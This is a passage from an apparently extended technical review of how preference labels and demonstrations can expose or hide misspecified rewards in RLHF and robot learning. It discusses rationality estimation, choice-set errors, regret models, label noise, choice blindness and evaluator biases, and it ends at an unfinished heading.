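In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced the computed ranking with human labels. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips of a simulated spacecraft landing and picked the better clip in each pair. Eleven other practitioners then adjusted the weights on the reward's eight components. All eleven could check whether their reward agreed with the labels pair by pair, but only six also saw the overall score. Systems trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The gap was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Learning the weights directly from the labels produced landing rates of 50% with the standard loss and 70% with a loss based on the score,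 a difference that was not significant. The simulator's default weights on the same eight components produced a rate of 100%, so a fully successful reward was possible, but the 148 labels were not enough to find it.

Labels can also prompt a person or a model to rewrite the reward altogether. In *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), people watched pairs of simulated driving clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, chose the better one and ticked boxes for what was satisfactory and what needed improvement. Unlike a bare preference, the ticked boxes indicate which aspect of the driving was at fault. GPT-4 then revised the program that computed the reward, and the resulting systems outperformed those from other methods of automated reward design. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) similarly let users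 explain their feedback, and corrected faulty rewards in three environments.

In the window, spacecraft and driving experiments, the people giving labels judged behavior by the real goal from the start. For example, the volunteers knew that the robot should open the window, and they had not been told to reward it for holding its hand near the frame. These studies are good evidence that people can correct a reward that differs from the goal they have in mind, but they do not test whether people notice a fault in the criterion they have been told to apply.

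### Four conditions for detection

A label is evidence against an objective if it is more likely when the objective is wrong than when it is right. In the traffic example, a label preferring ordinary driving has a probability of about 5% if mean speed is the right objective. If commute time is the right objective, and ordinary driving is better by 2 on that measure, the probability is 88%, about 19 times as high. A developer who initially gave commute time a one in ten chance of being the right objective should raise that to about two in three after one such label, and to 97% after two. In the subscription task, the equivalent probability was still one in ten after a thousand labels.

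For labels to expose the fault and lead to its repair, four conditions must hold:

1. The candidate set contains an output that contrasts with the faulty one.
2. The evaluator can see the bad consequence.
3. She judges by the real aim, even where the stated criterion differs from it.
4. The reward model can express the correction.

In an example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, whether preferences expose a wrong reward depends on which outcomes are compared. A reward for a self-driving car gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A person would rank these outcomes in the same order, so comparing them doesn't expose the error. Suppose a fourth option is a driving policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10%. Its average reward is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, which ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather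 stay parked. This one disagreement among six pairs lowers the score from 1 to 0.67 and shows that the penalty for crashing is too small. The penalty would have to exceed 90 for parking to rank higher.

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried Cao and colleagues' method on the tomato task, every trajectory came from a system heading for the sprinkler. Evaluators could reward it for passing more tomatoes on the way, but they never saw a trip to the tomatoes elsewhere on the grid, and the system never learned to go there. PBRR gets contrasting trajectories from a reference policy, and it worked about as well when that policy was a randomly initialised network. This suggests that covering different behaviour matters more than performing well.

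An evaluator can be shown the right pair of traffic recordings and still not see the problem. If the camera shows the highway but not the ramp, she sees fast traffic in one recording and slower traffic in the other. She will probably choose the recording with the blocked ramp, and her label will then count as evidence for mean speed.

An evaluator who can see that a ramp is blocked may still choose that recording if her instructions are to pick the one with faster traffic. People do respond to such instructions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people learned how a task worked, what its reward was and which statistic to judge clips by. When the statistic was regret, their labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than a control group's labels did. Such training is useful if the developers have the right criterion, but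 if the criterion is wrong, it removes the disagreement that would have revealed their mistake.

Finally, the learner must be able to make the correction that the labels call for. Cao and colleagues limit their correction to between −1 and 1 at each step. Suppose a proxy gives blocking the ramp 3 points more per step than ordinary driving. The largest possible correction subtracts 1 from blocking and adds 1 to ordinary driving, so blocking still leads by 1, however many labels the evaluator gives. They rescale large starting rewards to prevent this. A missing variable is harder to fix, because a reward model that receives only highway speeds cannot represent the queue on the ramp and can only treat the evaluator's objections as noise. The spacecraft study assumed that its eight components were enough to express the aim. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) aims to ensure this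 in advance by working out the basic objectives and measurable outcomes for each before using preferences to set the weights. Even if the reward model cannot express the correction, an engineer may still notice the problem by reading the labels.

The subscription task meets none of the four conditions, and fixing only one could make the result worse. If a developer added a cancellation notice to the candidate emails, an evaluator who knew only the request would rank it last, and training would steer the assistant away from the one email the customer needed.

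## Telling a wrong model of the task from noisy labels

An evaluator's objections look like random clicking if the reward model cannot represent the queue on the ramp. Ordinary fitting discards them as noise, but if no objective in the hypothesis space makes the person's choices look sensible, a learner could treat the objections as evidence that the space is wrong.

Tracking uncertainty over several objectives is not enough to tell a wrong model of the task from noisy labels. The probabilities of the objectives normally add up to 1, so feedback can shift probability from one objective to another but cannot make all of them less probable at once.

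### Estimating how rational a person appears

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose a test for robots that learn from people. In a demonstration, a person guides the robot's arm through the whole task. In a correction, she pushes the arm while it is working. Each objective $\theta$ in the hypothesis space gives every possible path $x$ a cost $C_\theta(x)$, and the chance that she demonstrates path $x$ is

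$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta C_\theta(x')}}$$

For two paths, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores multiplied by $\beta$, which measures how reliably the person picks paths with better scores. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best path.

Developers usually fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the objective, using Bayes' rule. If the person's behaviour fits every objective best when $\beta$ is close to zero, she appears irrational whatever she is supposed to want, and they treat this as a sign that her real aim is missing. (Doubling all the costs and halving $\beta$ would leave the predictions unchanged, so they hold the overall size of the cost weights constant.)

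Suppose a robot carrying a cup of coffee considers two aims, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. There are three possible paths:

| Path | Cost if the aim is the table | Cost if the aim is the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | 0 | 2 |
| Around the laptop | 2 | 0 |
| Away from the person's body | 1 | 2 |

The person is worried about her clothes, so she demonstrates the third path. With $\beta$ fixed at 3, that path has a probability of 4.7% under the table aim and 0.25% under the laptop aim. Both aims explain the path poorly, but it is 19 times more likely under the table aim, so a robot that began with even odds would assign 95% probability to her wanting the cup near the table.

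Now let $\beta$ be 0, 1 or 3, each equally likely at the start. At $\beta = 0$ the path has a probability of one third under either aim, which is higher than at $\beta = 1$ or $\beta = 3$. The probability of the table aim rises only to 59%, and the most likely value of $\beta$ is 0, at 62%. If the person had demonstrated the low path instead, the probability of the table aim would have reached 82%, and the most likely value of $\beta$ would have been 3.

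This calculation is too slow for corrections, which the robot has to interpret as it moves. For these, Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push with the weakest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is her push, $u^*$ is the weakest push that would have lowered the arm as much, $k$ is the number of dimensions she can push in, and $\lambda$ is the weight she gives to saving effort. With $k = 7$ and $\lambda = 1$, if she pushes almost straight down with a squared effort of 10 when 9.5 would have been enough, $\hat\beta$ is 7. If she pushes mostly sideways with the same effort when 1 would have been enough, $\hat\beta$ is 0.39, and she was probably not trying to lower the arm.

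The robot then scales down its usual update according to the probability that the correction concerned a feature in its model. To turn $\hat\beta$ into that probability, the researchers needed calibration trials in which they told people what to correct.

### The robot-arm experiments

Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The hypothesis space contained 19 weightings of three features: efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants were told to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right objective with a high $\beta$. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the robot's features represented, $\beta$ was low for every objective, and pooling the 12 demonstrations made this result clearer.

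Two variations were less successful. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and one such path led to the confident but wrong conclusion that she cared about the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the confidence, but the laptop objective still came out slightly ahead.

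The other variation produced the opposite error. Participants had to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot knew. The mathematically best path drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy. Together, the 12 demonstrations identified the right objective.

Another 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it, and $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot had a representation of the feature they were correcting. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) had already reported a user study in which the robot learned from such pushes as it moved. Its 12 participants corrected either the cup's height or its angle, and in half the tasks the robot had no representation of that feature. Estimating $\beta$ significantly reduced the error in the robot's final behaviour in those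 tasks (p = 0.001) but made no significant difference in the others (p = 0.9991).

Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. Ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning something wrong from it, but does not teach the robot what the person meant, so a robot that cannot represent the angle of a cup will keep tilting it.

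### When a wrong hypothesis fits well

Bobu and colleagues think their biggest limitation may be that a hypothesis space can lack the real aim and still explain the input fairly well. The misspecification then looks like slight noise, as happened when avoiding the body resembled avoiding the laptop. Larger hypothesis spaces make this more likely because they contain more objectives that could fit by chance. A language reward model can represent far more objectives than 19 weightings of three features, and it could explain many small sets of labels by an incidental property such as length. Bobu and colleagues suggest collecting more data and more varied data, since an objective that explains one input by accident is unlikely to explain all of them.

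Preference labels also provide less information for this test than demonstrations do. A person guiding a robot arm chooses one path out of many, so a path that suits none of the objectives stands out. An evaluator comparing two emails has only two options, and random clicking would pick each of them half the time, so a single label can never look very irrational.

The labels in the subscription task would pass the test easily, because the evaluator consistently picks the better renewal email, the reward model predicts her choices, and the estimate of $\beta$ is high. A low $\beta$ can reveal an aim that the evaluator has and the learner lacks, but not one that is also missing from her instructions.

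A low $\beta$ is also hard to interpret, because Bobu and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a wrong set of objectives from a wrong model of how people choose. Their formula assumes that the learner correctly represents the person's options and the criteria she used to compare them. If either assumption is wrong, the estimates of both $\beta$ and the objective can be misleading.

### Options the person did not have

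*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack on the shelf with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses. Either she cares about value, and the cheap pack is better for her by 2, or she cares about packaging, and the flashy pack is better by 2. With $\beta = 1$, she would buy the flashy pack 12% of the time in the first case and 88% of the time in the second. If the robot starts with even odds and sees her buy the flashy pack once, it becomes 88% sure that she cares about packaging. If it knew that she had seen only the flashy pack, the purchase would have a probability of 1 under both hypotheses,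 and the odds would stay even.

Estimating $\beta$ would not help here, because if she overlooks the cheap pack every week, she appears to be highly rational and to value packaging. The opposite mistake, where the robot assumes that an available option is unavailable, is easier to catch because the person disproves the assumption by choosing that option.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that learned from demonstrations how to cross patches of lava on grids. They generated random mismatches between the demonstrator's real options and the options the robot assumed, then measured the resulting loss. The median loss was zero in every class of mismatch, because the robot's beliefs usually did not shift enough to change its behaviour. They also proved that the average loss is zero if the person would choose the same demonstration from either set of options and each mismatch is as likely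 as its reverse, in which the real and assumed sets are swapped. Under these conditions, the reverse of each harmful mismatch helps by the same amount.

The worst losses came when each set contained options that the other lacked and the best option was only in the set the robot assumed. In extreme cases, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one possible and learns the opposite of what she wants. Small mistakes can also matter. In another grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, so she gave a long demonstration that ran through lava. The robot assumed she had rejected a path that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere, and it performed considerably worse as a result.

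With preference labels, developers at least know which two outputs the labeler saw. They are more likely to assume that someone rejected an option he never considered when they use demonstrations, such as the example answers that InstructGPT's contractors wrote. A contractor who writes a renewal email has probably not considered a cancellation notice, so his email is no evidence that he would have rejected one.

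### Labels that reflect regret

A learner can also be wrong about what people compare. Developers usually assume that an evaluator prefers the clip with more reward in it, although regret can predict people's choices better. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, set out the two assumptions side by side. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, both have the form

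$$P(\sigma_1 \text{ preferred to } \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\alpha S(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\alpha S(\sigma_1)} + e^{\alpha S(\sigma_2)}}$$

where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$ above. Under the summed-reward assumption, $S(\sigma)$ is the total reward in clip $\sigma$. Under the regret assumption it is the total of $A^*(s,a)$, which is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards, minus the value of acting perfectly from the start. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

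In an example from Dandekar and colleagues, a safe step leads to a final reward of 0, while a risky step leads to a choice between winning 10 and losing 10. An evaluator sees two clips that end straight after the first step. Neither step has earned anything yet, so a model based on summed reward predicts a 50–50 choice. A model based on regret predicts a strong preference for the risky step, because a perfect player would go on to win 10.

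Dandekar and colleagues propose that people's preferences depend on how they expect the particular system being trained to act. If the evaluator expects it to choose the winning action only 30% of the time, the risky step is worth $0.3 \times 10 - 0.7 \times 10 = -4$, and she will prefer the safe one. In their study, changing participants' beliefs about a system's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

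All of these labels are compatible with a single reward. A learner that assumes summed reward can fit a strong preference between two steps that received no reward only by assigning a reward to one of them. If its hypothesis space does not allow that, the preference will look like noise.

The same problem arises when people judge unfinished reasoning by language models. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people prefer a partial solution they expect to end well, even if it has not yet produced anything of value. Their regret-based training method improved results on mathematical reasoning and on data sets of human preferences.

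For complete answers to a single prompt, the two assumptions make the same predictions. The regret for answer $y$ is $V^*(x) - r(x,y)$, where $V^*(x)$ is the value of the best possible answer to prompt $x$. When two answers share a prompt, $V^*(x)$ is the same for both and cancels just as $c(x)$ did, but it does not cancel when the answers belong to different prompts. The best possible renewal email and the best possible lasagne recipe both have zero regret, however much good or harm they do. If evaluators judge by regret, comparing answers across prompts will not expose a prompt to which every answer is harmful.

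### Context that the learner lacks

Sometimes the evaluator has information about each case that the reward model doesn't receive. Suppose she can see which customers have moved their accounts elsewhere, and her candidates now include a cancellation notice. For customers who are staying, the renewal email is better than the notice by 4, so she prefers it 98% of the time. For customers who have left, it is worse by 4, so she prefers it only 2% of the time. If nine in ten customers are staying, she prefers the renewal email in 89% of all comparisons between the two.

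A reward model that receives only the request will score the renewal email higher by $\log(0.886/0.114)$, or about 2. The labels would look the same if every customer were staying, the renewal email were better by 2 for each of them, and the remaining 11% of labels were ordinary inconsistency. More labels of this kind would only make the 89% estimate more precise, and one customer in ten would still get the wrong email.

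Labelling the same cases twice would distinguish the two explanations. If a second evaluator labels the same customers from the same account records, the two evaluators should agree about 96% of the time if the cause is hidden context, and about 80% of the time if it is inconsistency. The developer has to record which customer each label belongs to, and the comparison assumes that evaluators would judge an unchanged case in the same way.

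### Asking about neglected features

If a learner can work out which part of the task its data leave open, it can ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that people may have neglected when demonstrating a task. They give each feature $i$ its own rationality $\beta_i$, so the chance of demonstrating path $\tau$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

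where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the amount of the feature in the path and $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the demonstrations. If a person's paths pass at varying distances from a laptop, she may not care about the laptop ($\theta_i$ is zero), or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it ($\beta_i$ is zero). The demonstrations cannot show which.

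The method measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the feature did or did not matter. High variation marks a feature as possibly neglected. A language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about, and the person gives new demonstrations with that feature in mind. When the method refits the objective, it uses the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the named feature and the old ones as evidence about the rest.

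In simulations with 10 initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this generally recovered the true objective faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real robot arm under three conditions. They measured the change in the learned objective's performance on a scale set by the range of true rewards among the test paths. Performance improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it only requested more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed its current behaviour. Participants who had only watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

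Much of the gain came from the weighting. Without it, performance fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature, and when all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were not significant. The weighting is justified only if the developers know what the person was attending to, which they learn by having the robot name the feature. Detection was also easy in this study because the robot always named the right feature and the researchers had told participants all four aims of the task beforehand.

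A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with preference labels. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. It then asks about the pairs of paths whose labels should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest advantage, 30.8%, came after four questions in a kitchen task where the demonstrations had neglected two features.

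Twelve people then answered ten questions per task. Correcting the robot's starting beliefs and telling people which feature to focus on each significantly improved the learned objective, and doing both helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers again supplied the correct classification of features as well-demonstrated, neglected or irrelevant.

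Directing people's attention also has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of naming it peaked early and then declined, because answers about that feature alone do not show how to weigh it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

Both methods can generate questions only about features already on a list, which excludes any feature the language model has wrongly removed. A subscription assistant with "customer still uses the software" on its list could ask whether that matters. If the list covered only tone, length and accuracy, the assistant would ask better questions about how to write a renewal, but it would not ask whether software use matters.

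### Two worlds with similar labels

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, asks how many labels a learner needs when only a few of them bear on what is wrong. The paper imagines two worlds that differ only on a share $\alpha$ of prompts. On these prompts the labels lean slightly one way, by an amount $\varepsilon$ from 50–50, and on all other prompts they are coin flips. Let $\gamma$ be the average loss from using one world's best policy in the other. Then for any learner that sees $n$ prompts drawn at random, there is a world in which its expected loss is at least

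$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\text{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

The factor $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ is the most that one label on an affected prompt can contribute to telling the worlds apart, and it is roughly $8\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

The paper's rule for generating labels contains a mistake. Labels favour the truly better answer with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in the first world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the second. The paper's example has two possible answers, and the better one in the first world is the worse one in the second. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and renewing is right in the first world and cancelling in the second. In the first world, renewing gets 55% of the labels. In the second, cancelling gets 45%, so renewing gets 55% again.

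The labels are therefore identical, and no number of them could tell the two worlds apart. The lower bound remains true but is much too weak, because it allows the loss to shrink as labels accumulate even though it cannot. A companion theorem states that a learner with an oracle that flags the affected prompts could solve the problem by taking a majority vote of the labels on those prompts. This theorem fails because the vote would come out the same way in both worlds.

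Both results hold for this example if labels lean towards the better answer in both worlds. Suppose one prompt in ten is affected and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. After 1,000 prompts, the bound guarantees a loss of at least 3.4% of $\gamma$ in one of the worlds. With the oracle, about 600 labels on affected prompts would bring the expected loss down to 5% of $\gamma$, and finding that many at random would take about 6,000 prompts. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.2, about 37 labels and 370 prompts would be enough. The number of prompts needed is proportional to $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, so it is large when evidence is rare and weak. The theorem does not make learning impossible, although the paper calls it an impossibility result. A developer who could recognise the affected prompts and deliberately collect more of them would also avoid most of the extra sampling that their rarity requires.

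The uncorrected rule happens to describe the subscription task better, because the labels there favour the renewal email in both worlds. If an oracle flagged the request, the developer would know where to investigate, but more labels from the same screen would not show which email to send.

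## Whether labels record a stable judgement

So far, we have assumed that a label records a judgement the evaluator holds, even if she sometimes misreports it. But people also label emails they have no view about. If they do this often, a developer might hope that better evaluators would make the labels more informative about the specification.

Feedback can be poor in three ways. An evaluator may make a random error, such as clicking the wrong option when tired. She may invent a preference on the spot between two equally good renewal emails, choosing the one that mentions the price because the previous customer had asked about prices. Or she may always choose the longer email because she takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developers meant "gets the job done". Asking her again a week later would expose many random errors, and rewording the question would expose many invented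 preferences, but neither would show that she was judging the wrong quality.

### How often people repeat a judgement

InstructGPT's evaluators agreed with each other 73% of the time, and people choosing "A", "B" or "tie" in *TaP* (2025) agreed close to 80% of the time. For HH-RLHF, a public set of labelled conversations from the AI company Anthropic, researchers and evaluators agreed on only about 63% of pairs. Disagreement between people can reflect real differences in taste as well as mistakes, so asking the same person twice is more informative. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten participants, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

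Suppose each participant has a favourite in every pair and picks it with probability $q$ on each occasion. The probability that she gives the same label twice is then $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which equals 68% when $q$ is 0.8. Under this assumption, one label in five is wrong by the participant's own standard. If five evaluators share the same favourite and err independently at that rate, their majority will pick it 94% of the time.

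Weaker preferences take many more judgements to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of judgements needed for a 90% chance of detecting a preference as about $2.63/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance from an even split. An 80% preference needs about 29 judgements, and a 56% preference needs about 731. Lee also proves that when the evidence is spread evenly over many kinds of prompt, no other way of distributing the judgements helps much. A developer can still remove random error by buying enough judgements, but this is expensive.

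### Choices that people do not recognise

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested whether evaluators would notice if someone reversed their choices. The 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and justified some of their choices in writing. On four trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading stating that they had selected it. Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and the original experiments, in which people chose between photographs of faces, produced a similar rate of 87%.

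One participant chose an explanation of why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other response, which calls Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". In 42 of the swapped trials, the participant's justification likewise drew on the response they had rejected. In 69 it drew on the one they had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to trace to either.

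The swap came after the choice, so the experiment does not show that 91% of labels are meaningless. The 69 justifications that matched the original choice suggest that many people still remembered their reasons. The page also showed only one response, whereas professional labelling tools often keep both in view. But a developer who asks evaluators to explain their labels, to find a fault in the task, should expect some of them to invent explanations that fit whatever is on the screen.

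### Why accuracy hides damaged labels

Wu then trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing a random share of its 160,800 training labels. Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Wu also measured the average gap between the two scores. Reversing 16% of the labels halved this gap for a model with 86 million parameters but barely changed its accuracy. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved when 33% of the labels were reversed.

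The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of this. If evaluators prefer A with probability $p$ and a share $s$ of the labels is reversed, the share of labels favouring A becomes

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p) = s + (1-2s)\,p$$

The table applies this to the two renewal emails, whose scores originally differed by 1.2. The last column shows how much accuracy Wu's smaller model lost at each level.

| Labels reversed | Share favouring A | Fitted gap in score | Measured loss of accuracy |
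|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 1.20 | – |
| 10% | 71% | 0.92 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 66% | 0.67 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 61% | 0.44 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so a gap of 0.44 counts as much as one of 1.2. With 30% of labels reversed, the model ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. The gaps therefore did not just shrink in proportion, which would have been harmless because every ranking would have stayed the same. Accuracy fell by only 4.5 points because it reflects the net change, so roughly 12% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right.

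The damage showed when Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The benefit of picking shrank as label corruption rose and vanished at 50%, although the scores the damaged models gave their picks kept rising with the number of responses available. Wu measured the benefit with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the results show lost agreement with that model, not directly with people.

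The effect of labelling errors also depends on which pairs are mislabelled. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps removed nearly all of the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. People are also least likely to repeat their own judgements on pairs with small gaps. However, the test is harsher than real labelling, because an evaluator who is unsure about these pairs would still label about half of them correctly.

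Such damage can go unnoticed. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, yet people found it only by reading the data months after release. Hardy, in *All that Glitters*, found a similar problem in ratings of classroom teaching, where standard metrics hid the poor quality of both the labels and the models.

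### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF and sort responses into four overlapping categories:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no preference at all.
- A **constructed preference** is one that she assembles from whatever the question brings to mind. People choose differently, for example, when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of a 10% mortality rate.
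- A **measurement artefact** comes from a fault in the process, such as not having read the response.
- A **genuine preference** is an attitude that she brings to the task, though it may not be fully settled.

One proposed way to distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences is to ask an evaluator the same question again later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, and check whether she takes the same position on related questions. If she changes her answer to an identical question, that suggests a non-attitude, while a change when only the wording differs suggests a constructed preference.

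Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to PRISM, an existing data set of scored chatbot conversations. They found 44 cases where someone had rated an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which might look balanced on one day and evasive on another. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions describe only the ratings that changed. The classification also relied partly on the content of each exchange, so the results are not independent evidence about which content produces non-attitudes.

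In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across all equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Inattention explains some of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

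In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of evaluators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the most inconsistent evaluators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. If inconsistency were symmetrical noise, removing inconsistent evaluators would have left the average ratings roughly unchanged.

This shows that the choice of evaluators affects the result. It doesn't show which verdict is right, since someone who rates every request at 95 would pass every consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. They also consider the objection that developers could handle inconsistency by estimating an error rate for each person. They reply that a single reliability scale would treat an answer with no preference behind it the same as an answer that is informative under one particular wording,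 although developers should discard the first kind and can learn from the second.

### Reading "helpful" as "informative"

An evaluator can pass all of these tests and still judge something other than the intended quality. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. They call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different qualities in different people.

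Suppose a customer asks how to cancel her subscription. One reply explains the cancellation policy in six paragraphs, and the other gives a link and one instruction. An evaluator who reads "helpful" as "informative" picks the long reply today and next month, whichever reply is shown first and however the customer words her request. The evaluator also picks the more informative reply in other pairs. Her labels accurately record a genuine preference, but the developers wanted to know which reply would get the subscription cancelled.

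Differences in how evaluators interpret a criterion can look like inconsistency, as hidden context can. Suppose 60% of evaluators read "helpful" as "informative" and choose the long reply, while 40% read it as "actionable" and choose the other. The reward model then learns a mild preference for the long reply that no individual evaluator has. To distinguish mixed readings from inconsistency, the developer has to ask the same person twice. People with a fixed reading would give the same answer both times, while people who chose the long reply at random 60% of the time would repeat their answer only 52% of the time.

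Even then, a lasting disagreement could mean that people have different values or that they understand the instructions differently. Different values might justify a system that adapts to each user, whereas different interpretations call for better instructions. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs* (2024) similarly separates rater error from faults in how the rating task was specified. To detect different interpretations, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing evaluators about how they understood the criterion, or using differential item functioning analysis, a statistical method for finding questions that work differently in different groups.

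Comparing groups of evaluators can reveal a misread word only if some group reads it differently. If every evaluator takes "helpful" to mean "informative", they will agree with one another and with their own earlier labels, so the data set will score well on measures of consistency. An interview might still reveal the misreading if the interviewer knows what the developers meant.

### Confident answers and missed errors

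People can also make the same mistake while trying to apply the right criterion. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who judged the answers. Some crowdworkers rated overall quality, while others marked specific errors. The researchers themselves then checked 300 answers for each type of error.

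Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Carelessness does not explain these mistakes well, because when the researchers included answers to a different prompt as an attention check, crowdworkers rated them lower more than 97% of the time. Agreement was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, which take effort to check, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

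Overall ratings reflected the same difficulty. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors much less. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, although better answers may also sound more assertive. The study used models from 2023, and its authors used their own judgements as the standard.

Newer studies find related biases in both people and models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of people, reward models and AI judges on responses that varied in features such as length, structure, vagueness and flattery. Reward models favoured flattering responses about as much as people did, which is consistent with reward models learning this preference from labels. AI judges favoured them much more than people did. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests AI judges for biases that include assertiveness and appeals to authority. In *Label Over Logic?*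 (2026), information about whether a person or an AI had written an argument affected people's judgements of its logic more than language models' judgements.

### Whether shared errors matter

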